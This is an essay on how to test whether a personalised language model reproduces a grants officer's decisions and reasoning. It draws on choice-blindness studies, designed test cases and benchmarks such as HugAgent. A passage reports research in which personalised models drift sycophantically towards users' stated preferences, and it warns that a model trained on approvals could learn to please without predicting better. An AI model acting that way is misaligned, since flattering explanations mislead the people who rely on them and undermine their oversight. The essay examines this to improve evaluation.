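Agreement rises from 80% to 91% on the 35 cases the model answers confidently, but the baseline rises too, because most of those answers are easy refusals. The model matches the officer on only two more of these cases than the rule does. In this example, its three mistakes were all refusals of applications the officer funded, and the officer would never see those applications if nobody checked the model's confident refusals. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 78% to 97%, so such mistakes could be more common than the foundation may be willing to accept.

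Selecting cases this way works only if the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Among answers with a stated probability of about 90%, roughly nine in ten should be right. The Brier score measures this together with the model's ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = average of (probability of a grant − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew only that the officer funds 30% of applications, and gave each one a 30% chance, would score 0.21. The officer's model therefore has to score below 0.21 before its probabilities are worth anything. Park and colleagues used a similar comparison for 200 of their participants, scoring the model's stated probabilities against the distribution of answers in the whole sample.

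Anastasia Panfilova, a researcher at St Petersburg State University, likewise says in the CNews article that people should treat a twin's answer as a forecast with a measured uncertainty and confirm its reliability for each task.

### When the base model changes

A score applies only to the combination of language model, prompt and records that was tested. If the provider replaces the model, the predictions may change even if the officer's records don't. The foundation should therefore keep the test files, prompts and scoring rules, and rerun the test before relying on the new version.

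A validation that switches to a new underlying model also needs to run its baselines again. When Park and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, agreement on the General Social Survey rose from 68.3% to 72.8% for simulations given interviews and surveys, and from 56.2% to 60.4% for those given only demographic facts. The advantage of the fuller records hardly changed, going from 12.1 to 12.4 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from Opus 5.5 being better at predicting Americans' answers in general.

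In the economic games, the result even reversed with a newer model. With GPT-4o, the average error was 0.284 for simulations based on interviews and 0.304 for those based on demographic facts. With Opus 5.5, the errors were 0.285 and 0.274. The interviews seemed useful with the old model and slightly harmful with the new one, mainly because the demographic simulations had improved.

Two versions of a model can also get the same total while matching different decisions. A new version of the officer's model might match 48 decisions again, but miss six that the old version matched and get six others right. The tester should compare the two versions case by case and show the officer where they differ. If the foundation then adjusts the prompt until the new version does well on the same 60 cases, those cases no longer measure how it will do on new ones, so the next test needs fresh decisions.

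## Testing for the same reasoning, not only the same answers

The officer's model matched 48 of the 60 held-out decisions. Even if it had matched all 60, it might have weighed the applications differently from the officer, and nobody would notice until an unusual application arrived.

### Why different reasoning can fit the same decisions

Psychologists met this problem when they began fitting equations to expert judgement. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman argued that a weighted sum can predict a clinician's conclusions well without describing how the clinician thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, so a chemical analysis can't distinguish them. A weighted sum might fit the decisions of an officer who refuses everything above £40,000 and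 then looks only at track record, because it too scores expensive projects and weak applicants lowest.

Hoffman's argument is about how the officer reaches a decision. The fitted weights may still show which features affect the decisions and roughly how much, at least for applications like those in the log. A foundation that wants to know whether a high cost makes approval less likely can use the weights without believing that the officer does arithmetic.

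Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives another reason to doubt the weights. It reviews tasks such as predicting students' grades from test scores and earlier marks. Equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as fitted ones, as long as every piece of information was on a common scale and counted in the right direction.

A calculation shows why. If the officer's four criteria vary equally and independently across applications, the total scores produced by two sets of weights, *w* and *v*, have a correlation of

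correlation = Σ*wv* ÷ √(Σ*w*² × Σ*v*²).

If the criteria are uncorrelated, scores using weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 correlate with scores using four equal weights of 25 at 2,500 ÷ √(3,000 × 2,500), or 0.91. If applications that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, with a correlation of 0.3 between every two criteria, the figure rises to 0.97. The officer's stated and implied weights differ sharply on need, but their scores still correlate at 0.91 and 0.96 under the same two assumptions. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the foundation funds the top 30%, correlations this high mean the same decision on roughly nine applications in ten.

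A high score on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right weights. It is better evidence that the model uses the right criteria in the right direction, since a model that scored expensive projects higher would soon make mistakes. Equal weights also do worse when applicants who score well on one criterion tend to score badly on another, as would happen if the neediest applicants usually had the shortest track records.

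More varied cases can reveal wrong weights, but no number of cases removes an ambiguity that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divided a decision-maker into a set of preferences and a "planner", the procedure, flawed or not, that turns preferences into actions. They proved that for any complete pattern of behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. If an officer is harsher on badly formatted applications, for example, several explanations can fit every decision the officer will ever make. The officer may value neatness, or may care only about good projects and let bad formatting cloud their judgement. In theory, the officer could even want to fund the worst projects and get every decision wrong.

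Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, including one in which a perfectly rational person wants only to do exactly what they do. They argued that a sensible account is likely to be more complicated, because it has to describe both the person's preferences and their mistakes.

Despite this result, a foundation can still predict the officer's decisions and test what they depend on, including whether formatting affects them. It can learn a good deal from that alone. But even if formatting affects the decisions, concluding that the officer cares about formatting requires an assumption from outside the decisions, for example that the officer's considered statements about their aims are mostly true.

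### Designed cases

A designed case is a test case built so that two rival accounts of the person's reasoning lead to different answers. Suppose the tester suspects that the model gives more weight to need than the officer does. The tester writes down two policies that are identical except that one ignores need.

The two policies give the same verdict on 54 of the 60 ordinary cases, so those 54 can't show which policy the officer follows. The other six are barely enough to show it. If the officer picked between the policies at random, all six verdicts would match the same policy about 3% of the time, and at least five would about 22% of the time. At this rate, the foundation would need about 300 ordinary applications to find 30 on which the policies disagree, so the tester writes 30 instead.

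In half of the 30 cases, the applicant has a good track record, a reasonable budget and clear local benefit, but the people served would manage well without the project. A policy that counts need refuses these applications, and one that ignores it funds them. In the other half, a project with a middling record would meet a desperate need, so the two policies give the opposite verdicts. Both kinds are needed because this officer refuses about 70% of applications. If all 30 cases were of the first kind, an officer who was merely strict would appear to care about need.

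Both policies should give a clear result on every designed case, because the officer's decisions are least consistent on borderline cases. The tester mixes the designed cases with ordinary ones so that the officer is less likely to guess their purpose, and collects the officer's answers before showing any of the model's.

| Answer given | Officer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The one that follows from ignoring need | 24 | 9 |
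| The one that follows from counting need | 6 | 21 |

Given these totals, the officer and the model agree on at least 3 and at most 15 of the 30 cases. The maximum is 15 because they can both ignore need in at most 9 cases and both count it in at most 6. Whichever cases they agree on, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times if the officer and the model were equally likely to count need.

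The model that matched 80% of ordinary decisions therefore matches at most half of the designed ones. The tester chose the designed cases because they are difficult in one particular way, so the second figure doesn't predict the model's everyday performance. But it gives the foundation reason to be cautious about using the model in programmes where such cases are common. For example, a new food aid scheme might attract many recently formed groups that serve people in desperate need.

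A designed case can only distinguish between the accounts the tester thought of. The officer could be responding to something neither policy mentions, such as how confidently the application is written. If need was extremely low in all six cases in which the officer did count it, the officer may be treating it as a threshold.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each designed case starts from a suspicion about how the model reasons, and altering real applications is a good way to find such suspicions. The tester changes a single fact in a file, such as the size of the budget, and checks whether the model's verdict changes. The model can judge hundreds of altered files overnight, but the officer can't, so the tester asks the officer to judge a sample of the changes that reversed the model's verdict and a sample of those that didn't. Without the second sample, the test would miss facts that change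 the officer's verdict but not the model's.

Some of the model's verdicts will change by chance, so the tester also reruns the unaltered files. If 3 of 40 verdicts change in that rerun and 5 of 40 change when the tester lowers the need, the test provides only weak evidence that need affects the model's verdicts.

Changing only one thing in an application is difficult. If the tester cuts the budget for a new roof from £40,000 to £5,000, the applicant looks incompetent, and a refusal may reflect doubts about the applicant rather than the cost. The effect of one fact can also depend on another. An officer who accepts high costs only from experienced applicants will react to a larger budget in some applications and ignore it in others, so the tester should make the same change to several kinds of application.

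The altered details should include some that ought to make no difference, such as the applicant's name, the order of the sections or the formatting. If changing the formatting changes the model's verdicts but not the officer's, the model's sensitivity to formatting did not come from the officer's decisions.

### Changing the person, the topic or the evidence

For a swap test, the foundation could instead give the model 140 decisions by an officer elsewhere and check whether the model's agreement with the foundation's own officer falls. The other officer should refuse a similar share of applications, because otherwise a fall might reflect only a difference in strictness. If the model still matched 48 of the 60 decisions, it would not be using anything individual in the records. A fall would show that it uses something in them, though this could be as shallow as a list of favoured applicants.

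A transfer test keeps the person and changes the topic. The test set already contains one, because it includes 20 decisions on arts projects and the model's records include none. Remembered precedents would help the model little there, so a good score would be better evidence that it has learned how the officer weighs things. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the officer may judge arts projects by different priorities. In the lottery study by Fuławka and colleagues, people's reasons similarly depended more on the problem than on the person.

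People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may respond differently to new evidence, so the tester can also add evidence to a case and ask how the person's view would change. Suppose two officers would both fund a community kitchen, one because of the applicant's track record and the other because the community needs it. A referee then reports that the applicant's last project finished a year late. The first officer may withdraw support while the second does not.

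### HugAgent: predicting how opinions would change

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to opinions on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). Of more than 120 people recruited, 54 remained after quality checks. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then read about a change, such as keeping camera footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem, and gave new ratings. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, without revealing the new ratings in the conversation.

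The models had two tasks. The first was to infer a belief from the person's other answers, for example whether more accurate technology would make the person more or less favourable to cameras. The second was to predict the ratings people gave after an imagined change. These predictions counted as correct if they were within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale. This is generous, since a model that answers 3 out of 5 is counted as correct whenever the person answers 2, 3 or 4.

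To estimate how consistent people were, Li and colleagues invited some of them back after 14 days. Eighteen completed the retest, and the researchers kept the 13 whose demographic answers were consistent. These 13 agreed with their earlier answers 84.8% of the time on the first task and 85.7% on the second (95% interval: 81% to 90%). People who return and fill in forms consistently may also be steadier in their opinions than the other participants.

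The best models came within about seven percentage points of retest agreement when inferring beliefs. They did worse at predicting changes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 68.6% and GPT-4o scored 63.1%. The "Global Majority" baseline, which used no information specific to the individual, scored 58.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 38% of the gap between this baseline and retest agreement, and GPT-4o closed 18%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

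The swap and transfer tests used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The table shows how often they predicted the new ratings correctly.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the topic | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 44.6% | 33.1% |
| Another person's interview on the topic | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Demographic facts only | 39.8% | 32.1% |

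Both models' accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when they received someone else's interview, so they clearly used what the individual had said. But the size of that fall overstates how much they had learned. With the wrong person's interview, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing, which scored 43.1%, and with the right one it beat the majority baseline by only five points. It did better against the baselines on average error, which was 1.29 points on a five-point scale, compared with 2.54 for the majority baseline and 1.88 for random guesses. A tester who runs a swap test should therefore report baselines alongside the result, on more than one measure.

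Interviews helped the models much less when they covered a different topic from the one being tested. Compared with demographic facts, an interview with the right person improved GPT-4o's results by about 5 percentage points when it was on the wrong topic and by 23 when it was on the right one. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gains were 1 point and 27 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not carry a person's way of reasoning from one subject to another.

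That is a plausible explanation, but missing information could produce the same result. Someone's thoughts on cameras may not reveal whether they would trade a neighbourhood's character for cheaper housing. The full input on the right topic also included survey answers, so the person's starting opinion may account for part of its advantage. Asking people who know the participant well to make the same predictions would help separate the two explanations. If a friend could predict views on zoning from the interview about cameras and the model couldn't, the model would more likely be at fault.

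The models' most common mistake was to miss that a view would change at all, and this was the main source of errors about direction across the systems tested. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's opinion would change 49.4% of the time and the direction of change 88.9% of the time. The retested participants scored 80.0% and 96.7% on the same measures. Llama 3.3 70B was better than GPT-4o at predicting whether an opinion on healthcare would change, at 68.1%. For the officer's model, the tester should separately score the cases in which new evidence changed the officer's mind. Otherwise, if most new evidence changes nothing, a model that always predicts "no change" would look accurate.

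Supplying more of each interview raised accuracy at inferring beliefs by about 5 percentage points, though the estimate was uncertain, while accuracy at predicting changes stayed within 1 point of where it started. In a test on 23 people's views of cameras, replacing everything after the first seven questions with talk about the weather did not reduce accuracy, but removing the first seven caused a large drop. A few early answers seem to have contained most of the useful evidence.

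### The limits of self-reported reasons

*HugAgent* scores its models against people's descriptions of themselves. The ratings of reasons record what participants believed mattered to them, and the new opinions are participants' predictions of how they would react to a hypothetical change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simplify or rationalise their reasoning when they explain it.

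This matters because the interview and the questionnaire can contain the same mistake. An officer who wrongly believes that need drives their decisions will probably say so in an interview and then rate need highly in a questionnaire. A model could predict that rating perfectly from the interview, even if the officer's decisions contradicted both. The retested participants' high agreement does not rule this out, because people can be consistently wrong about themselves.

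The foundation can avoid the problem by testing the model against decisions. The officer decides a case, receives the referee's letter and decides again, and the model has to predict the second decision. Asking the officer to explain the change is still useful, but the tester should score the explanation separately from the decision.

Researchers have also tried to carry a person's decision pattern from one task to another using choices alone. In one approach, a neural network reduces someone's choices in one task to two numbers. A second network turns those numbers into a model that predicts the same person's choices in another task. The resulting models made better predictions for the people they were built for than for others, and this also held for people whose data was not used in training.

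This is more encouraging than the *HugAgent* result, but the tasks were much more alike than the topics of cameras and zoning. Some people played two-step and three-step versions of the same game, and others identified handwritten digits at different levels of difficulty and time pressure. Nobody knows exactly what the two numbers mean. They could reflect how quickly someone learns or how cautious they are, which would help little in predicting what a grants officer thinks about need.

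### Models built to imitate a person's reasoning

Some developers try to give a model the person's reasoning directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RPM*, began with a user's past questions and answers. A language model picked out the features of each question that might have influenced the answer, then grouped similar features into factors. When the possible answers were fixed, the system calculated how often the user had given each answer when a factor was present:

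tendency towards an answer = past cases with the factor and that answer ÷ all past cases with the factor.

If 50 of the officer's 140 recorded applications came from new organisations and the officer refused 40 of those 50, the tendency to refuse new organisations would be 80%. The language model then received each past question with its factors and the user's real answer, and wrote an explanation leading from the question and factors to the answer. For each new question, the system found past cases with similar features and used their explanations as examples for its own reasoning.

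Neither the tendencies nor the explanations show why the user answered as they did. If new organisations also tend to submit expensive projects, the 80% may be due to the projects' cost. The explanations are guesses by a model that had already been given the user's answer, and it could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite decision.

The system improved predictions. Using GPT-4o-mini, it chose the right tag for a film 56.1% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the best rival method, and its average error in predicting product ratings was 0.26 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.31. It also came closer to the wording of researchers' own paper titles and did better on opinion questions, though the "users" in the opinion test were 46 countries. The structure evidently captured something useful about how people answer, because the error on product ratings rose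 to 0.39 when Kim and colleagues replaced the system's examples with simpler explanations written without the features and factors.

To assess the reasoning, the researchers recruited five crowd workers for each of 200 examples. The workers rated each explanation on qualities such as persuasiveness, faithfulness and consistency with the user's behaviour, and they rated the system's explanations favourably. Because the workers were not the users, they could judge whether an explanation made sense of the records, but not whether the user had reasoned that way. A swap test would help, because if another user's explanations worked equally well in place of the user's own, the explanations would contain little that was personal.

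In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) built models of individual judges who write in Hebrew. They first trained each model to predict the next word in a judge's decisions, then trained it on instructions and responses generated automatically from the same decisions. Each stage adjusted only a small number of parameters, which makes it practical to train a separate model for each judge even when there is little text to learn from.

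This combination produced text closer to the judges' own in vocabulary, style and meaning than the other personalisation methods the researchers tried. Razumenko and colleagues also report that the models' output was indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges. That is an achievement in a language with relatively little training material, and it would matter to anyone drafting rulings.

Similarity between a model's text and a particular judge's is stronger evidence that the two write alike than that they reason alike. "The applicant has shown good cause" and "the applicant has not shown good cause" differ by one word but can lead to opposite rulings. Measures of meaning are more reliable than word counts, but they can also give high scores to two passages that discuss the same considerations and reach different conclusions. Text that passes for a particular judge's may also resemble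 judges' writing in general, or repeat phrases that many judges use. A written judgment is a justification prepared for readers, so it may leave out whatever first inclined the judge towards one side.

Other researchers have predicted judges' rulings instead of their prose. Models trained on a single judge's cases predicted that judge better than a general model trained on far more cases, and the patterns they learned did not carry over to other judges. This is the result a swap test is meant to detect. Because it concerns decisions, it is better evidence of individuality than similar wording would be, but it doesn't identify the reasons behind the rulings. To examine those, a tester could take a case the model has not seen, change the fact that the model's draft treats as decisive, and ask both the model and the judge whether the change would reverse the ruling.

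## Asking the person to approve the model's reasoning

Showing the officer the model's explanation and asking "Is this how you think?" takes a minute, whereas designed cases and altered files take days to prepare. This can reveal gross errors, such as an explanation based on a criterion the officer has never used.

A yes is much harder to interpret than a no. In the designed cases, the officer mostly ignored need, while the model mostly counted it. But the officer had given need 30 points out of 100, so they would probably approve if the model's reason for refusing a project was that people could manage without it. The model would pass because its reason matched what the officer believed about their own decisions, even though they had mostly ignored need when making them. Endorsement, the person's approval after seeing the model's output, can be even weaker evidence because of choice blindness,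 in which people defend choices they never made.

### Defending someone else's answer

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports are included. They were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked less alike.

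Raters found participants' explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, while others described the face they had chosen.

Choice blindness also affects opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated abstract moral principles, and the others rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. Participants read these answers aloud and explained them.

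Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they mentioned a suspicion only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Strong opinions helped only somewhat, as participants still missed 31% of the reversals when they had rated a statement 1 or 9.

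Later studies found the effect in political surveys too. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). False feedback about their survey answers made American voters see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to competing candidates (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they did not report the change (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017).

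In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect by having 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of their choices, the website showed them the rejected reply as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. Language models classified the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. About 21% of the justifications drew on the substituted reply, 34.5% drew on the reply the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Many people therefore gave their original reasons even though they did not object to the swap.

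The foundation would not deceive the officer about a decision, but presenting an explanation as "how you think" still encourages the officer to look for reasons why it fits.

### Noticing without objecting

Some participants in these experiments may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

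In the first experiment, people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. With black-and-white faces, they picked out only 29% of the unreported swaps. In both experiments, people's pupils widened after unreported swaps as well as reported ones. Some people thought they had pressed the wrong key, while others assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to studies that use card tricks, where people would have different reasons for keeping quiet.

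Weak preferences also explain part of this. Participants in both experiments reported fewer swaps when they had been unsure of their choice, and some appear to have changed their minds. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolates detected about 85% of swaps, and another in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct. But the evidence on personal importance is mixed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that it made no difference.

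This debate matters for theories of self-knowledge, but it does little to make endorsement a reliable test. An officer who overlooks a wrong reason will approve it by mistake, and one who notices it may still approve it out of politeness or because it seems nearly right. Both errors are most likely on close decisions, where the tester most needs to know which reason decided the outcome.

Rejections can also mislead. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (*The right face at the wrong place*, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they had reached those outcomes through an incorrect action. If an officer says "That isn't how I think", that is a reason to investigate the explanation, but the explanation may still be right.

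### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

A person may also approve an explanation because it is too general to be wrong. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each what looked like an individual description. All the descriptions were identical, and Forer had taken much of the wording from an astrology book. On average, the students rated how well the description fitted them at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Forer effect.

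A language model can easily write something similar for the officer: "You look for a convincing plan and sound finances, but you are willing to take a risk on a newcomer when the need is clear." Most grants officers would accept this as a description of themselves. It also leaves open how clear the need must be and how much risk is acceptable, so it could accompany either a grant or a refusal.

The tester should therefore ask for explanations of particular decisions, including what would have changed them. An explanation such as "I refused because the applicant has never managed more than £5,000, and I would have funded a pilot at that price" is easier to get wrong than a general one. The tester can then change the price and ask both the officer and the model to decide again.

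### How a model can win approval

A personalised model can also use what it knows about the person to write an explanation they will like. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 13 models with and without a user profile and records of earlier conversations. One of its measures was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or balanced. Another model scored the answers, and a score of 100 meant no drift towards the user's preferences.

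Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to 1. Reversing the preference stated in the profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite position. Asking the models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary helped only partly. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score with a profile and past conversations from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 without any personal information.

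The study measured what the models wrote and did not test whether users approved of it. The foundation also wants its model to follow a profile. But if the profile lists need as a priority, the model may mention need in its explanations even when something else determined its verdicts, and the officer would then be approving their own words. To check for this, the tester can reverse the priorities in the profile and run the same applications again. If the explanations change and the verdicts don't, the explanations are a poor guide to what determines the verdicts.

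Training the model on the officer's approvals could make this worse. The model might learn which explanations the officer likes without learning to make better predictions, and the approval rate would still rise.

Approval can also rise because the person's views move towards the model's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people expressed more of the assistant's opinion in their writing, and their answers to a later survey also leaned towards it.

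An officer who reads a hundred explanations that put track record first might likewise start to give track record more weight. How long such influence lasts is uncertain. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues found that altered survey answers shifted voting intentions in Sweden, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such change in Argentina.

The foundation can watch for this by hiding the model's output for a random half of new applications until the officer has decided. If the model and the officer come to agree more often on the applications where the output was visible, the explanations or verdicts are probably influencing the officer. If the officer's decisions change on both halves, the tester can compare them with decisions from before the model was introduced, although other events could also explain a change.

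### A blind choice between explanations

It is better for the officer to write down their reasons first and then choose between several explanations without knowing who wrote them. In the invented example, the foundation borrows applications for which another foundation's officer has already recorded decisions and reasons. The first foundation's officer decides each case and writes two or three sentences of reasons before seeing anyone else's. The personalised model and an unpersonalised version do the same.

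The tester keeps 60 applications on which both officers and both models reached the same verdict, so that the officer can't rule out any explanation by its verdict alone. An editor who doesn't know where each explanation came from then gives them all the same length and tone, without changing the reasons. This prevents the officer from choosing the model's version because it is better written, or rejecting it because it sounds like a chatbot.

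For 40 of the applications, the officer sees the table's four versions in random order and picks the one closest to their own reasons. The officer also marks each pick as a good match or only the best available, because they have to pick one even when none matches well.

| Version | What it controls for | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model's reasons | (the version under test) | 17 |
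| Generic model's reasons | Sensible reasons that would suit almost any officer | 14 |
| Other officer's reasons | Specific, realistic reasons that belong to someone else | 4 |
| Personalised model's reasons with the main one changed | Choosing by wording or minor details | 5 |

If the officer picked at random, the personalised model's version would win about 10 times, and it would win 17 or more only about 1% of the time. A tester who looked only at this comparison would report a success, but the officer picked the generic version almost as often, and chance could easily explain a difference of three. The personalised model gives plausible reasons, but little evidence suggests that they are the officer's own.

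The altered version tests whether the officer was paying attention to the main reason. The officer preferred the original to the altered copy by 17 to 5, a split that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. If the officer had chosen the two equally often, the choices would probably have depended on something else, and even a high score for the model would mean little.

If the officer often picked the other officer's version, the two might think alike, or this officer might be drawn to any explanation with concrete detail. Comparing the reasons that the two officers originally wrote would help to distinguish these possibilities.

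The remaining 20 applications test the procedure itself. In these, the officer's own reasons, edited like the others, replace the personalised model's version, and the altered copy is made from them. The officer picks their own reasons 16 times, or 80%. A model that gave exactly the officer's reasons should therefore be picked about 32 times out of 40, far more than the 17 times this one was. If the officer had recognised their own reasons only six or seven times, the test would have been too insensitive for the model's low score to count against it. Grassi and colleagues' participants were much better at picking out swapped photographs than swapped faces, so a tester can't assume that people recognise every kind of material equally well.

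If the officer had picked the personalised model about 30 times and the generic one only a few times, that would have been good evidence that the personalised model gives the reasons the officer would give. The designed cases are still the better test of whether those reasons drive the model's decisions.

### Why other people cannot choose for the officer

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, provide some indirect evidence against asking colleagues to judge which explanation sounds most like the officer, which the foundation may be tempted to do because sixty blind choices take time. They studied how people informally test language models on tasks from their own work, then built an automated version that rewrites standard coding problems for a particular kind of user and judges the answers from that user's point of view.

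Rewriting the problems could reverse the result. Language models judging on behalf of an invented beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons with the original problems and 94% with the rewritten ones. To check such judgements, the researchers asked six graduate students to make some of the comparisons on behalf of an invented beginner or advanced programmer. On the original problems, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on the rewritten problems, where the answers were longer and harder to compare.

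The sample included only eight comparisons with rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The students also judged on behalf of imaginary people, whereas colleagues may know the officer well. Still, outsiders agreed least on the personalised material, where the foundation would need them most. Even perfect agreement among colleagues would show only that they share an impression of the officer.

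Letting another language model choose has its own problems. Wu told 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was in the conversation. But when Wu argued for the rejected reply and asked the models to reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

After the officer has made the blind choices, a colleague who doesn't know which version came from which source can compare the main reason in each version the officer picked with the main reason the officer wrote down beforehand. If the officer wrote "accounts unclear" and then picked an explanation based on cost, they may have left something out of their note, or the explanation may have persuaded them.

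## When the person's own judgement is the wrong standard

The model disagreed with the officer on 12 of the 60 held-out decisions, and the score counts all 12 as the model's mistakes. Some may be the officer's mistakes, or cases where the officer had no firm opinion. A developer could excuse any poor model on these grounds, so the tester needs a way to tell when a person's answer really is a bad standard.

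### When there is no settled view to match

Some inconsistencies are too regular to be the random variation that a retest measures. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets worth about the same on average and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

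In 42.5% of the responses, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. Careless answers would have produced about as many reversals in each direction. Students also said their preferences were just as strong when they reversed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. When pricing, they start from the amount they could win and lower it too little to allow for the risk. When choosing, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

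The weight people give to an attribute can depend on the question in the same way. *The Construction of Preference* describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people preferred the programme that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. A grants officer might choose the needier of two projects, but name only a small sum when asked how much extra the foundation should pay for the greater need.

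A person's judgements can also depend on when they are collected. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated the importance of salary, holidays, commute and office before and after choosing between two job offers. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of the attributes on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6, and had recovered only to 4.8 a week later. Ratings of how desirable each feature was, however, returned to about their original level within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment with 82 students.

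That recovery suggests that the decision only temporarily disturbed a stable preference, which is one reason to keep the person as the standard. People can also settle many conflicts themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning how someone could exploit the inconsistency by repeatedly selling them one bet, swapping it for the other and buying that one back for less. Economists later eliminated reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

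The other two students kept all their answers and insisted that even the conflicting ones expressed their true feelings. If an officer chooses one application over another, scores the other higher, and stands by both answers, there is no single ranking for the model to match. The foundation can still test the model on the kind of question it will answer at work, but in that case good results on yes/no verdicts would be little reason to trust it to rank applications.

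### When people depart from their own policy

A person can have a clear policy but apply it inconsistently because of tiredness or distraction. A model that captures the policy without the lapses may make better judgements than the person it copies, which psychologists call judgemental bootstrapping.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their own judgements. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less psychotic from the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg used as the correct answer. He modelled each psychologist as the weighted sum of questionnaire scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. In 25 of the 29 cases, the model matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.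 The average gain was small, with a correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists, but most models still did better than their psychologists on new cases, even when built from a tenth of the ratings.

If a judge's departures from their own weighted sum are pure noise, the effect follows from two equations:

judge's accuracy = match × predictability × consistency

model's accuracy = match × predictability.

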